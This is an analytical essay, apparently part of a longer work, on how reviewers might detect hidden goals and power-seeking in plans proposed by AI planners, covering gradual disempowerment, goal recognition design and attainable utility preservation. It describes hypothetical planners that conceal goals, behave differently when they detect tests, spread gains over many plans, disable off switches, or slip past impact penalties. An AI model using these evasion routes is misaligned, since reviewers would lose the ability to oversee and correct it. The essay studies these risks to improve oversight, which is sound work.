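Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that misaligned AI would be dangerous even if the instrumental convergence thesis were false. They compare such AI to superintelligent extraterrestrials who arrive with unpredictable goals and the power to enslave or destroy humanity. People need very specific conditions to flourish, so most goals that ignore those conditions would be bad for them. If so, reviewers should check how a plan affects those conditions as well as what the planner gains.

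### Checking for losses

The strongest fix for the check follows this advice. Reviewers would reject a plan if it gave the planner unexplained power or seriously reduced other people's ability to get what they want. They still wouldn't have to guess the planner's goal.

Reviewers would not need a complete account of human values either. As TurnTrout argued, most human catastrophes would also be catastrophes for agents with quite different goals. In his example, breaking a fish tank destroys a fish's ability to live there, even if no fish is in it at the time. Reviewers could therefore look for damage to things that nearly everyone relies on, such as farmland and electricity.

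The repaired check can catch plans that a search for gains would miss:

| Plan | Planner's gain in power | People's loss | What reviewers have to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe factory that takes over the regional grid | Control of the grid | Control of their electricity | Who ends up running the grid |
| Soil treatment | None | Farmland | What happens to the soil after year ten |
| Fusion generator | None | Safety from attack | That people can turn it into a bomb |
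| Looser safety thresholds on a grid | None | Reliable electricity | How the grid behaves without early shutdowns |

In the shoe factory case, reviewers can find what they need in the plan itself. For the other three plans, they have to predict what will happen after people carry them out. The generator is especially hard because its first effect is to make people better off.

The reasoning behind the check has changed too. Need was a claim about the world, so a single counterexample could refute it. The premise that replaces it is that a plan cannot cause a catastrophe without causing a large and lasting loss of humanity's ability to get what it wants. This is true by definition, so it would hold even if AI systems never sought power.

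Instrumental convergence therefore no longer supports the check. It can help reviewers decide which losses to look for, because most people would not want to lose the things that are useful for most goals. But it is a thesis about what agents will try to get, so reviewers can't use it to predict what a generator will do once millions of people own one. The check was meant to spare reviewers from forecasting a plan's effects, but it now depends on how well they can do that.

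Reviewers will also have to tolerate some losses. A new factory may put an old one out of business, and people can misuse almost any useful technology. If reviewers rejected every plan that made anyone worse off, they would approve very little, so they have to predict how large each loss will be and how long it will last.

Marklund and colleagues point out that designers can usually fix a particular failure once they identify it, but that too many failures are possible to list and exclude in advance. Reviewers who forecast losses face the same difficulty. They could keep a standing list of questions, such as whether anyone could turn a design into a weapon, and put them to several independent AI systems. That question alone would have exposed the danger in *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*. But a planner that knew the list could look for a harm the questions don't cover.

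## Hidden goals that the approved plan already serves

The Excess premise, that a catastrophe takes more than the stated task needs, fails if people ask for the very thing the planner wants.

Suppose a government asks an AI for a plan to build data centres, and the AI's hidden goal is for as much computing capacity as possible to exist. The AI submits a good plan, with sensible sites, suppliers and power stations. An AI that only wanted to help would have submitted the same plan. Computing capacity is useful for a very wide range of goals, but the plan contains no trace of the hidden goal, because all the capacity in it is a permitted effect.

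People already approve projects like this on a large scale. The United States had 5,427 data centres at the end of 2025, and companies had announced plans for 3,969 more, according to Goldman's *Americans are rallying against data centers. Surprisingly few are actually getting built* (2026). Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) put the capacity under construction in late 2026 at 58 gigawatts, compared with 65 gigawatts already operating. For comparison, New York City's demand for electricity peaks at about 10 gigawatts.

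### When the honest and self-serving plans are the same

Whether the two planners submit the same plan depends partly on how people word the request. Suppose there are three workable plans:

| Plan | Capacity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 8 gigawatts | $240 billion |
| Medium | 10 gigawatts | $290 billion |
| Large | 14 gigawatts | $380 billion |

If people ask for as much capacity as $300 billion will buy, both planners submit the medium plan. If people ask for at least 8 gigawatts at the lowest cost, the honest planner submits the small plan, while the self-serving planner would prefer the large one, whose extra six gigawatts would be a trace. But the self-serving planner may still submit the small plan, because eight approved gigawatts serve its goal better than a rejected plan. The review would then limit what the planner gets, but the reviewers would learn nothing about its goal.

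A defender of Excess could point out that ten gigawatts of computers are not a catastrophe, but people could ask for more. Suppose they want a single computing system to run their power stations, factories and armed forces, and they want no human operator to be able to interrupt it, because interruptions have caused expensive failures. The request now covers power, resources, continued operation and freedom from correction. A planner that wanted AI to take all of these from people permanently could do so by carrying out the request exactly, and its plan would contain no trace of that goal.

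Few governments would knowingly ask for all this at once. They could more easily reach the same result through a series of smaller requests, which is a problem for the Place premise.

### Why one plan fits many goals

The data-centre planner is an example of a general difficulty in inferring what an agent wants from what it does. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) uses Markov decision processes, the model of decision-making behind the power theorem, to study how far an observer with unlimited data could narrow down an agent's reward function.

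For an optimal agent, the observer can narrow it down only to a group of reward functions that all have the same best actions. Skalse and colleagues give an exact condition for belonging to this group. A reward function R₂ has the same best actions as R₁ if there is a function Ψ such that, for every state s and action a,

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

and the two sides are equal exactly when a is a best action under R₁. Here s′ is the next state, γ is the discount rate, and E is the average over the states that might come next. Ψ(s) turns out to be the most that an agent with reward function R₂ can collect from s onwards. If we lower R₂ for an action that is already worse than the best one, the condition still holds. Infinitely many goals therefore produce the same behaviour.

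Observers who see only the agent's actual path learn even less. As in Krakovna and Kramar's model of training, the rewards for states the agent never visits can be almost anything, as long as they don't give it a reason to leave the path. For the data-centre planner, these states might include a world with a hundred times as much computing capacity, or one where nobody can switch the planner off. Reviewers would most like to know what the planner wants in those situations, but they can infer very little about that from one plan for ten gigawatts.

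Reviewers could ask for more plans, including plans for invented tasks on which an honest planner and a self-serving one should differ. This would narrow the range of possible goals, but by less if the planner can tell which tasks are tests. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proved that when a system can adjust its behaviour to signs of a test, passing a finite set of tests shows only that it belongs to a class of systems that would all pass. He also trained a small language model that complied perfectly when the prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation, but behaved differently when the prompt only implied one. He still considers such tests useful for finding failures, but argues that ruling out the remaining possibilities would take information beyond the system's inputs and outputs, such as evidence about its internal workings.

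### How long a goal can stay hidden

Reviewers may be able to change the situation so that different goals require different actions. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) developed a method for this in *Goal Recognition Design*. They start with a list of goals an agent might have and measure how many steps it can take before its actions reveal which one it is pursuing. This measure, worst case distinctiveness, is the length of the longest path that could be the start of a shortest route to at least two of the goals.

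In their example, passengers enter an airport hall and walk to either the domestic or the international gates. A passenger can walk four steps straight ahead before having to turn left or right, so the worst case distinctiveness is four. A single well-placed barrier reduces it to zero without lengthening anyone's route.

In a slightly larger case, an agent starts at (0, 0) on a grid and moves one square right or up at each step. It is heading for either (4, 3) or (3, 4), both seven steps away. If its first six steps are three to the right and three up, in any order, it reaches (3, 3), and observers still can't tell where it is going. They can tell only after the seventh step, so the worst-case distinctiveness is six.

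Some routes reveal the goal sooner, since a fourth rightward step rules out (3, 4). But 20 of the 35 shortest routes to (4, 3) pass through (3, 3), and an agent that wants to hide its destination can choose one of these without travelling further. Observers can block the two steps that lead into (3, 3). Both destinations are still seven steps away, but the routes to them can then share only the first four steps, up to (2, 2).

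Reviewers who read a complete plan see its last step, so in the grid example they would know the destination. The shared steps matter when people approve a project in stages. For example, buying land, connecting it to the electricity supply and putting up a building are much the same whether a data centre will store hospital records or train a more powerful AI. If reviewers approve these stages first, they may not learn what the data centre is for until most of the money has been spent.

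A hidden goal is harder to detect when the whole approved route satisfies it. Suppose the agent is told to go to (4, 3), but its hidden goal is to reach any square seven steps from the start. Following the instructions fully achieves that goal. The same seven steps serve both goals, and the plan has no later step that could distinguish them. Blocking squares doesn't help as long as the agent can still reach (4, 3) in seven steps. The same problem arises with the planner whose goal is to acquire computing capacity when people ask for as much capacity as their budget will buy.

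Keren and colleagues assume that agents take the shortest route, that each action's result is certain, and that observers see everything. They later relaxed the first assumption in *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2015). Spare time gives an agent more opportunity to hide its goal. If the agent could move in any direction and had nine steps, it could walk to (3, 4) and still reach (4, 3) in time. *Goal Recognition Design with Nonobservable Actions* covers agents whose actions observers can only partly see, and proposes placing sensors where they would reveal goals sooner.

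All these methods need a list of possible goals to distinguish between. They are useful for testing a specific suspicion, such as that a planner's hidden goal is to acquire computing capacity, but a check that relies on such a list is no longer goal-agnostic.

### Gains spread over many plans

Even if every catastrophe requires more than people would permit in a single plan, the planner may be able to spread those requirements across several plans. Suppose that each of 100 plans transfers 1% of the decisions people still make to AI systems. No single plan would alarm a reviewer, but people would be left with only about 37% of their original decisions (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

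In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose control of their future in this way without any AI trying to seize it. They write that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because both depend on people. About 60% of US national income pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems replace people in these roles, firms and governments will have less reason to look after them.

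Each step could be reasonable for whoever takes it, such as a firm that automates because its competitors do or a state that automates its army because its rivals do. Repairing the damage in one area can cause problems in another. For example, if a government supports people who have lost their jobs, they depend on its payments while it no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible outcome in which the economy looks prosperous but nearly all its activity serves AI operations, such as "building vast computing infrastructure." A planner that valued computing capacity would then achieve its goal almost completely, and people would have approved every step that led there.

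In this account, the process doesn't require a hidden goal, but a planner that had one could speed it up by choosing between equally good plans. Suppose two plans for a warehouse cost the same and work equally well, but only one keeps human dispatchers. A planner without a hidden goal might choose at random, while one with the goal of reducing human influence would always choose the plan without dispatchers. Neither choice goes beyond what the task needs, so neither is a trace of a hidden goal. Over a thousand warehouses, the first planner would keep dispatchers in about 500 and the second in none.

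### Gains made after a plan ends

A planner may also get its chance to pursue a hidden goal long after people have carried out a plan. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes AI systems that seek influence and at first gain it by being useful. They earn money for their owners, or give sensible policy advice so that more people consult them. As with deceptive alignment, rewarding good behaviour does not remove these systems.

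People may eventually depend on automation so heavily that they could not recover if many systems failed at once. Systems that seek influence would then have less reason to cooperate, and a war or a serious cyberattack might be enough to make them stop cooperating. Every plan that gave them influence could have included an honest account of its effects. The plans might also be hard to undo. Christiano told AXRP that after people have delegated work to something like 100 billion AI workers, almost everyone doing anything in the world will be an AI that doesn't want the change reversed.

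One commenter thought *What failure looks like* misled readers into imagining a catastrophe without robot armies. The commenter argued that if AI systems end up in control against people's wishes, they must at some point command more military force than people can resist. This supports Need, since the catastrophe still requires power. But it doesn't support Excess or Place if people had already given AI systems that power, a little at a time, because each transfer was useful.

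People might not approve so many steps without noticing their combined effect. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that accounts of gradual disempowerment underestimate how much people will resist. He finds that *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario include the feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out the feedback that could slow it down. People discuss what new technology is doing to them, form movements and fight over it. He expects major conflict to begin even before very advanced AI arrives, because people will act on what they expect it to do.

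The reaction to data centres partly supports him. Goldman cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed them, and Cleanview counted nine states with a governor or governor-elect who had promised or imposed a pause. But the pauses have had little effect so far. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026) reports an analysis which found that, of about 21 gigawatts of capacity planned in areas with a pause, only about 2.3 were likely to be delayed. Most pauses stop new applications but leave existing approvals in force, and many projects had already been approved by the time people noticed what was happening.

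### Whether motives matter once people know the effects

Defenders of plan review can reply that if the permitted effects are harmless, the planner's motive doesn't matter. Skalse and colleagues make the similar formal point that uncertainty about a goal does no harm, for a given purpose, if every goal that fits the evidence would lead to the same result. If people carry out the data-centre plan exactly as written and the planner has no further role, they get the same buildings whatever the planner wanted.

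A hidden goal that the approved plan already serves may not affect an AI's choices now, but it may affect them when circumstances change. Suppose a new data centre is equally likely to serve hospitals or AI companies. One planner values either result at 1. Another values hospitals at 0 and AI companies at 2. Both expect a value of 1 from building, so they make the same choice. Later, the chance that a new centre will serve AI companies rises to 90%. The first planner still expects 1, but the second expects 1.8. If both value a new railway at 1.5, the first will propose the railway and the second will propose more data centres.

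Skalse and colleagues prove that a goal can fit everything an agent did in one environment and still place almost any value on its actions in a new environment where those actions have different probabilities of leading to each result. The hidden goal therefore matters again as soon as people ask the same planner for another plan or let it revise the approved one.

The reply also assumes that reviewers know the effects are harmless. They can know this only by forecasting what the data centres will do, so they would be judging effects instead of applying the goal-agnostic check.

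If the permitted effects turn out to be harmful, defenders of the claim that hidden goals leave traces can blame what people permitted. An honest planner's identical plan would have done the same damage, so looking for a hidden motive would not have prevented it. This explanation of the harm seems right, but it implies that a plan can serve a catastrophic hidden goal without containing a trace of it. The remedy is to be more careful about what to permit, which again requires people to judge effects.

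A planner's goal may also influence what people ask for. Perhaps the government asked for data centres because an AI adviser had recommended them the year before. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 language models for advice on investments, courses, careers and business ideas. AI appeared in about 75% of the models' five-item lists, usually first.

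There is no correct figure to compare this with, so the researchers also tested the models on questions with known answers. In pairs of closely matched jobs, the AI-related ones paid about 2.7% more, but replacing an ordinary job title with the AI-related one raised the models' salary estimates by about 10%. The study shows that advice can lean towards AI before anyone has written a plan to review, though nothing in it suggests that the models had a hidden goal.

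### Comparing plans from independent planners

Reviewers could try to expose any surplus by asking several independent planners for the plan that does the job with the fewest resources, which fits well with Drexler's open agency model. If people need 8 gigawatts and one planner proposes 14, its plan will look excessive next to a rival's plan for 8. Reviewers can measure the extra 6 gigawatts without knowing what the planner would use them for. The comparison also gives them an estimate of what the task needs, which they might not be able to work out themselves.

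The comparison works only if at least one planner doesn't share the preference for a surplus. Planners could all propose too much capacity without colluding. Trabelsi and colleagues found that all 11 models overestimated salaries for AI-related jobs more than for matched jobs outside AI. If planners from different developers similarly overestimated future demand for AI, they could all propose 14 gigawatts, and reviewers would take this as the amount people needed.

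The cheapest plan may also be the one that gives AI systems the most control. A warehouse without human dispatchers, for example, saves their wages. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition over costs to be one of the main forces removing people from decisions, so reviewers who always chose the cheapest plan would add to that pressure. They could instead compare how much power each plan gives to AI, and pay more for a plan that gives less. But they would have to decide how much more to pay, and they might reject honest but ambitious plans.

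Even with a perfect comparison, we can detect only the resources a plan acquires beyond what the task needs. If the 8 gigawatts that people asked for already serve the hidden goal, then even the plan that completes the task with the fewest resources serves it.

### Keeping a running total

Reviewers who record what earlier plans gave AI systems could also limit the total computing capacity, electricity, money and decision-making authority given to those systems, and reject any plan that would take a total over its limit. This extends the goal-agnostic check to a series of plans, because reviewers can add up these totals without knowing a planner's goal.

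Reviewers should measure the total loss from a fixed starting point. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines such a measure for a person who relies on an AI adviser. It takes what the person could have achieved at the start without the adviser and subtracts what they can now expect to achieve, judging both by the person's original goals. In the example of the 100 plans, reviewers who compare each plan only with the situation just before it will see a loss of 1% every time, even though the total loss from the original situation is 63%.

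Deciding what to count is harder. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much those systems spend without supervision. But they say researchers still have to find the thresholds beyond which people would lose too much influence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that gradual disempowerment needs a clear formal definition even within military AI, and warns that people might not notice small losses of control until they have already given up their authority. Reviewers can therefore count gains without judging their effects, but they have to judge those effects to choose a sensible limit.

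The timing of the count matters too. Goldman says companies are planning 565 gigawatts of computing capacity in the United States, but the real estate professor Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh expects them to build only about 180 gigawatts over the next decade. Developers often apply in several places for one project, then choose the best site. Reviewers would therefore greatly overestimate the total if they counted applications, but if they waited for construction to begin, they would often be too late to withdraw approval.

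Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more value a limit sacrifices, the more reason people have to get around it, and that countries without limits may become richer and more powerful than those with them. A company that reached its limit in one country could build its next data centre in another, where the first country's reviewers would have no authority.

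## Measuring gains in power when the goal is unknown

Reviewers who keep running totals of electricity, money and computing capacity can count only the kinds of power they have thought to list. A general measure of power that worked for any plan would make it easier to defend Visibility, the premise that reviewers can recognise a gain in power without knowing the planner's goal.

The best-developed candidate is attainable utility preservation (AUP), which defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Reviewers would choose a few test goals, which can be unrelated to the planner's own goals. They would estimate how well the planner could achieve each one after the plan, and how well it could if people did nothing instead. A large difference would suggest that the plan changes the planner's power.

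AUP was originally a method for training AI systems, not for reviewing their plans. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) were worried about rewards that leave something out. For example, a factory robot might break expensive equipment because its designers forgot to penalise it for doing so, and correcting the reward afterwards wouldn't repair the equipment. Nobody can list every such side effect in advance, so AUP penalises the robot for changing its ability to pursue other goals. Broken equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designers should have specified.

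### The formula

The penalty is the average change in what the agent could achieve:

Penalty(s, a) = (1/n) × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

- s is the current state of the world, a is the action under consideration, and ∅ is doing nothing.
- n is the number of test goals, and Σᵢ adds up the results for all of them.
- Qᵢ(s, a) is the most discounted reward the agent could expect on test goal i if it took action a now and then did whatever was best for that goal.
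- The vertical bars turn a decrease into a positive number, so that gains and losses both count.

The agent doesn't pursue the test goals. It pursues its assigned task, and its reward for the task, R, is reduced by the penalty:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a)

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. This averaged version comes from *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020). The original version summed the changes and divided by a scaling term, such as the total the agent could achieve by doing nothing, so that the units of the test goals would not matter.

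Reviewers are not training the planner, so they need only the penalty. They can treat the whole plan as the action a and reject any plan whose penalty exceeds some threshold.

Measuring the change for each goal separately stops gains and losses from cancelling out. If a plan doubled the planner's ability to achieve one goal and removed its ability to achieve another, the planner's average ability could stay the same, but the penalty would be large. This method gives every plan a number, even though, as Tarsney argues, options that open some possibilities and close others may have no clear ranking by power.

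### Four plans

Suppose the test goals are making steel, running large computations and writing music, and the planner could achieve each at level 10 if people did nothing. Reviewers receive four plans: a modest one, a power grab, a legitimate factory and a useful design that people could later turn into a weapon. The last plan appears twice in the table because its score depends on whether the reviewers' forecast includes the misuse.

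| Plan | Steel, computation, music | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Modest plan | 11, 9, 10 | 0.67 |
| Power grab | 40, 35, 10 | 18.3 |
| Legitimate factory | 30, 30, 10 | 13.3 |
| Dangerous design, misuse left out | 10, 10, 10 | 0 |
| Dangerous design, misuse included | 0, 0, 0 | 10 |

For the power grab, the changes are 30, 25 and 0, which average 18.3. The modest plan changes two goals by 1 each, so its average is two-thirds.

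The measure easily separates the modest plan from the power grab, and reviewers don't have to know what the planner wants. The factory is harder to separate from the grab. A threshold of 15 would let the factory through and stop the grab, but only if the estimates are accurate. If they could be 30% too low, a grab with a true score of 18.3 might score only 12.8. To be sure of stopping it, reviewers would have to set the threshold below 12.8, and they would then reject the factory too.

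The factory does give the planner more power, so AUP's measurement is correct. The alarm is false because AUP measures how much power a plan provides, and only power beyond what the task needs is a trace. If success-conditioned convergence holds, and most successful plans for very hard tasks are dangerous, false alarms may also be hardest to avoid on the tasks where people most want help.

Reviewers could instead compare each plan with an honest plan for the same task. If the factory plan is the baseline, it scores 0, and the same plan with the grab added scores 5, because the differences are 10, 5 and 0. Like comparisons between independent planners, this method needs at least one honest plan and can't detect a hidden goal that the factory already serves.

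Even with a perfect forecast, the dangerous design scores 10, which is less than the factory's 13.3, so any threshold that stops the design also stops the factory. Losses can't exceed 10 in this example because an ability can't fall below zero, whereas gains have no upper limit. The design causes an average loss of 10 and the factory causes none, so a separate limit of 5 on losses would stop the design and allow the factory. But this again shifts from checking gains to checking losses, and it still doesn't separate the factory from the grab.

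### What reviewers have to forecast

The two rows for the dangerous design describe the same plan. The score is 0 if the reviewers' model of the world ends on the day people publish the design, so the reviewers can measure the misuse only if they foresee it.

Reviewers also have to decide how to treat unlikely events. Suppose they see a 1% chance that people will misuse the design and reduce all three values to 0. Each expected value is then 9.9, and the penalty is 0.1, less than for the modest plan. Averaging over possible futures can therefore make a small chance of catastrophe look less serious than a slight change that is certain to happen. Reviewers would need a separate rule for the worst outcomes.

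The length of the comparison also matters. In one example from Turner and colleagues, people will shut an agent down unless it disables its off switch within two time steps. The only test goal is to stay on. If the agent does nothing for one step, it can still disable the switch at the next, so disabling it immediately hardly changes what the agent could achieve, and the penalty is 1. Comparing staying on with being shut down instead gives a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the discount rate γ = 0.996 used in their experiments.

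Their solution was to simulate a longer period of inaction after each choice. In one simulation the agent disables the switch and then does nothing, and in the other it does nothing throughout and gets shut down. Reviewers can likewise compare the world they expect some years after a plan is carried out with the world they would expect at that time without the plan. Simulating a longer period includes more delayed effects but makes the forecast less reliable.

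The planner may also be better than its reviewers at using what a plan provides. Each Qᵢ depends on the best the planner could do, so reviewers who underestimate its abilities will underestimate the score. For example, they might think a new laboratory leaves the planner's steelmaking at level 10 because they don't know about a process it could develop there. Reviewers can least reliably see gains in power when the planner is far more capable than they are.

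### Choosing the test goals

The scores also depend on the list of test goals. If reviewers added seven more goals like music, which neither the grab nor the factory affects, the grab's score would fall from 18.3 to 5.5 and the factory's from 13.3 to 4. If every goal were like music, the grab would score 0. A threshold is therefore meaningful only for a fixed list of goals.

Turner told AXRP in 2021 that test goals should generally have the same form as the goals people give an AI. A useful test goal might concern objects such as vases or machines, but not the exact position of every molecule in the air. Choosing such goals requires some knowledge of which features of the world matter, but not a full account of human values.

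A short list may still work if abilities tend to rise and fall together, as they would if money and electricity help with most goals. Early experiments on AUP gave this idea some support.

### Gridworlds and SafeLife

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli tested AUP in five small grid worlds, each with one side effect that the agent should avoid. They compared it with an ordinary agent and with relative reachability, an earlier method by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues that penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. They also tried a version of AUP that penalised only decreases in ability.

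| The agent should not | AUP | AUP, decreases only | Relative reachability | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a crate into a corner for good | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Bump into a person | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Disable its off switch | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Rescue a vase, then put it back in danger | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Stop a pallet on its way to a person | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

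The off-switch test shows why AUP counts gains as well as losses. An agent that avoids shutdown doesn't lose any ability, so a penalty for decreases alone gives it no reason to leave the switch working. The full penalty is large because the agent gains much more ability by staying on than it would have if it were off.

The test goals were random numbers assigned to states, with no information about crates or people. The standard setting used 30 goals, but five were enough in the crate test. Turner and colleagues took this as evidence that the abilities to achieve different goals are correlated. The agents that passed the off-switch test had a perfect model of their tiny world. A version that lacked such a model and compared only one step ahead disabled the switch at ordinary settings of λ.

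In 2020, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli moved to SafeLife, a set of game worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow, change and die by fixed rules. The worlds had billions of possible states. The agent earned reward for creating or removing certain cells, and they measured how much it disturbed fragile green patterns that had no effect on its reward.

Turner and colleagues used a single test goal. A neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number, which served as the goal's reward. On four tasks, the AUP agent caused 27.8%, 39%, 63% and about 75% of the side effects of an ordinary agent. It earned 111% of the ordinary agent's reward on the task where it caused 39% of the side effects, but it earned less than the ordinary agent on one of the others. Turner and colleagues suggested that destroying patterns reduces an agent's ability to achieve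 many goals at once, so one goal can be enough to detect it. When they set λ, the weight on the penalty, too high, the agent stopped moving.

These results show that a measure with no information about people's preferences can detect some kinds of damage. They are weaker evidence that such a measure would work for reviewing plans, because the agents weren't choosing plans to get past it and their worlds contained no institutions, weapons or rival planners.

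### What counts as doing nothing

AUP needs a baseline, and the obvious choice, doing nothing, is often unsuitable. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that an AI driving a car on a highway would probably crash if it did nothing. Similarly, if a planner already runs a power grid and doing nothing would cause a blackout, a plan that only keeps the grid running will look like an enormous gain in power.

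Reviewers also have to choose when the comparison starts. In one variant, the baseline was the state of the world before the agent acted. That agent stopped the pallet in the last grid-world test because it treated a change that would have happened anyway as something to prevent. In another variant, the baseline was the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. That agent rescued the vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward and then put the vase back, because in the baseline the vase fell off and broke.

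Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli avoided both problems by starting a new comparison at every step, but this can discourage an agent from preventing harm it has set in motion. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will break a vase. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so closing the door counts as a change and the agent has a reason to leave it open. Turner acknowledged to AXRP that he didn't know a clean way to let agents prevent such damage without also encouraging them to undo the useful results of their work.

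Resetting the baseline for every plan would also hide gradual gains, as in the example of the 100 plans. A fixed baseline would show them, but reviewers would then have to separate the planner's effects from everything else that had changed.

Lindner and colleagues note that in a chaotic environment almost any action changes some detail of the future, such as next month's weather. If an impact measure counts all such changes, a more accurate forecaster will predict large effects from almost every action and have a reason to do nothing. Turner thought AUP would suffer less from this than measures of physical change, because a different pattern of rain in an uninhabited valley barely affects what the agent can achieve. Lindner and colleagues still consider the problem open, and add that people would welcome some large effects.

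### Real power that the penalty misses

Turner himself described a more serious weakness, which is that the test goals are only substitutes for the goal the agent gains power to serve. A very capable agent could look for a plan that greatly improves its ability to achieve its own goal while leaving its measured ability on the test goals about the same. In the four-plan example, such a plan would score 0, with values of 10, 10 and 10, even if it raised the agent's ability to achieve its hidden goal from 10 to 1,000.

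He proposed using the agent's assigned goal as the test goal, so that any gain in the agent's ability to achieve its assigned goal would also be a gain on the test goal. He also changed the penalty to count only increases and to ignore immediate reward. The agent could then do its job without penalty, as long as it didn't make itself more able to do the job later. In the off-switch world, the agent now disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or less. The simplest earlier version had disabled it at values up to 1.

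Other researchers made several objections:

- The assigned goal is usually not what people really value, so limiting an AI's ability to achieve it may not protect people's ability to get what they want.
- The task and the penalty now pull directly against each other. Depending on λ, the agent might either do nothing or pursue its goal as if there were no penalty.
- The penalty can ignore a disaster that doesn't help the agent. One critic imagined an AI that designs viruses in a laboratory. If it accidentally let one escape and caused a pandemic, the penalty might be zero, although the AI would pay a penalty for reading biology textbooks.
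- It is unclear what becoming more able means. Turner compared the idea to telling a factory manager to make many paperclips this month without increasing production capacity. A critic asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, or switch to a steel supplier whose product caused fewer defects.

Turner replied that he had designed this version for superintelligent agents, where he expected power-seeking to be the main danger, and that he still thought the idea had some merit. But he largely accepted that his equations didn't work as well as he had hoped. He also acknowledged an unsolved loophole. An agent that can restrict its own future actions can change its abilities as measured by the formula, without giving up the benefits of the power it has gained.

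The fix has a more basic problem in plan review, because it requires knowing the agent's goal. It compares the agent's power with the goal its designers assigned, but a planner with a hidden goal gains power for that goal instead, which reviewers don't know.

In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner wrote that he had a way to reduce an agent's impact, AUP, but no way to reliably prevent AI from seeking power. He had earlier said on AXRP that he leaned towards thinking there was no clean way to penalise gains in power within the usual framework, where an agent maximises a reward. He also expected competition to push companies to permit more impact than was safe. A review threshold would face the same pressure. If a company raised its threshold to 20 so that it could build its factory, it would also approve the power grab.

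### Whose power to measure

AUP measures the agent's abilities, although people care mainly about their own. Turner's explanation was partly that designers know what actions a robot can take but would struggle to list everything a person can do. He also argued that if people can still redirect the robot, its abilities put a rough lower limit on theirs. For example, if the robot can still repair a broken machine, people can have it do the repair for them.

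That argument depends on the robot accepting correction, and reviewers can't assume that a planner with a hidden goal will do so. Such a planner might keep all its abilities while people lost theirs. The measure can also overstate a plan's danger. If a plan ends with people switching the planner off for good, the planner's ability to achieve all three test goals falls from 10 to 0, so the plan scores 10, the same as the design that destroys everything.

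*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) instead measures people's power, meaning how much they can achieve, and describes an AI that tries to increase it. In one example, a robot opens a series of boxes, each containing switches that control different parts of the world. The person can use only some of the switches, and the robot hands those over immediately. It keeps the rest because handing them over would delay opening the next box. If a box contains ten switches and the person can use four, the robot keeps six and so gains more power than the person, even though it doesn't seek power for its own sake.

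Reviewers who measured only human power would approve of this. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) suggests that a robot's gains in power may not be a problem if people's power rises too. This is reasonable if the robot's goal is to help people, but a planner with a hidden goal could use the six switches later. Reviewers would therefore also have to check the planner's gains and forecast how it might use them.

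They would also have to decide what counts as human power. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* includes settings for how far ahead to look, how reliably people must be able to achieve a goal, and how evenly power should be spread. With a short horizon, the soil treatment from the grain example could look like an improvement.

### Recent extensions

AUP has also become part of larger safety designs. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, February 2026) gives an AI five objectives in strict order of priority: defer to people, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid large or irreversible effects, and do the assigned task. Because of this order, no amount of success at the task can make up for breaking a safety rule.

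Nayebi uses a version of AUP for the fourth objective, adapted to an agent that can't see the whole state of the world:

Penalty = (1/k) × Σᵢ |E∅[uᵢ] − E′[uᵢ]|

Here k is the number of test measures, and each uᵢ assigns each state of the world a number between 0 and 1. E′ is the average over the states the agent expects after its action, and E∅ is the average over those it would expect if it did nothing. One measure might be whether people can still switch the agent off, and another whether the agent's values remain unchanged.

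Under the paper's assumptions, such an agent does best by waiting for human approval, telling the truth and leaving the off switch usable. Nayebi also argues that it does poorly by accumulating options, because the varied test measures make the penalty grow. The baseline depends on how the environment would develop without the agent's action, and monitors kept separate from the agent could estimate this. Separate monitors would also be useful in plan review, since a planner that supplied its own baseline could choose one that made its plan look harmless.

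The proofs concern an agent that has these five objectives or a close approximation, so they don't apply to a planner with a hidden goal. Nayebi says the framework isn't a ready-made solution for current language models, and developers would still have to find ways to teach them the objectives. The averages also have the weakness described earlier, that a small chance of catastrophe adds little to the penalty.

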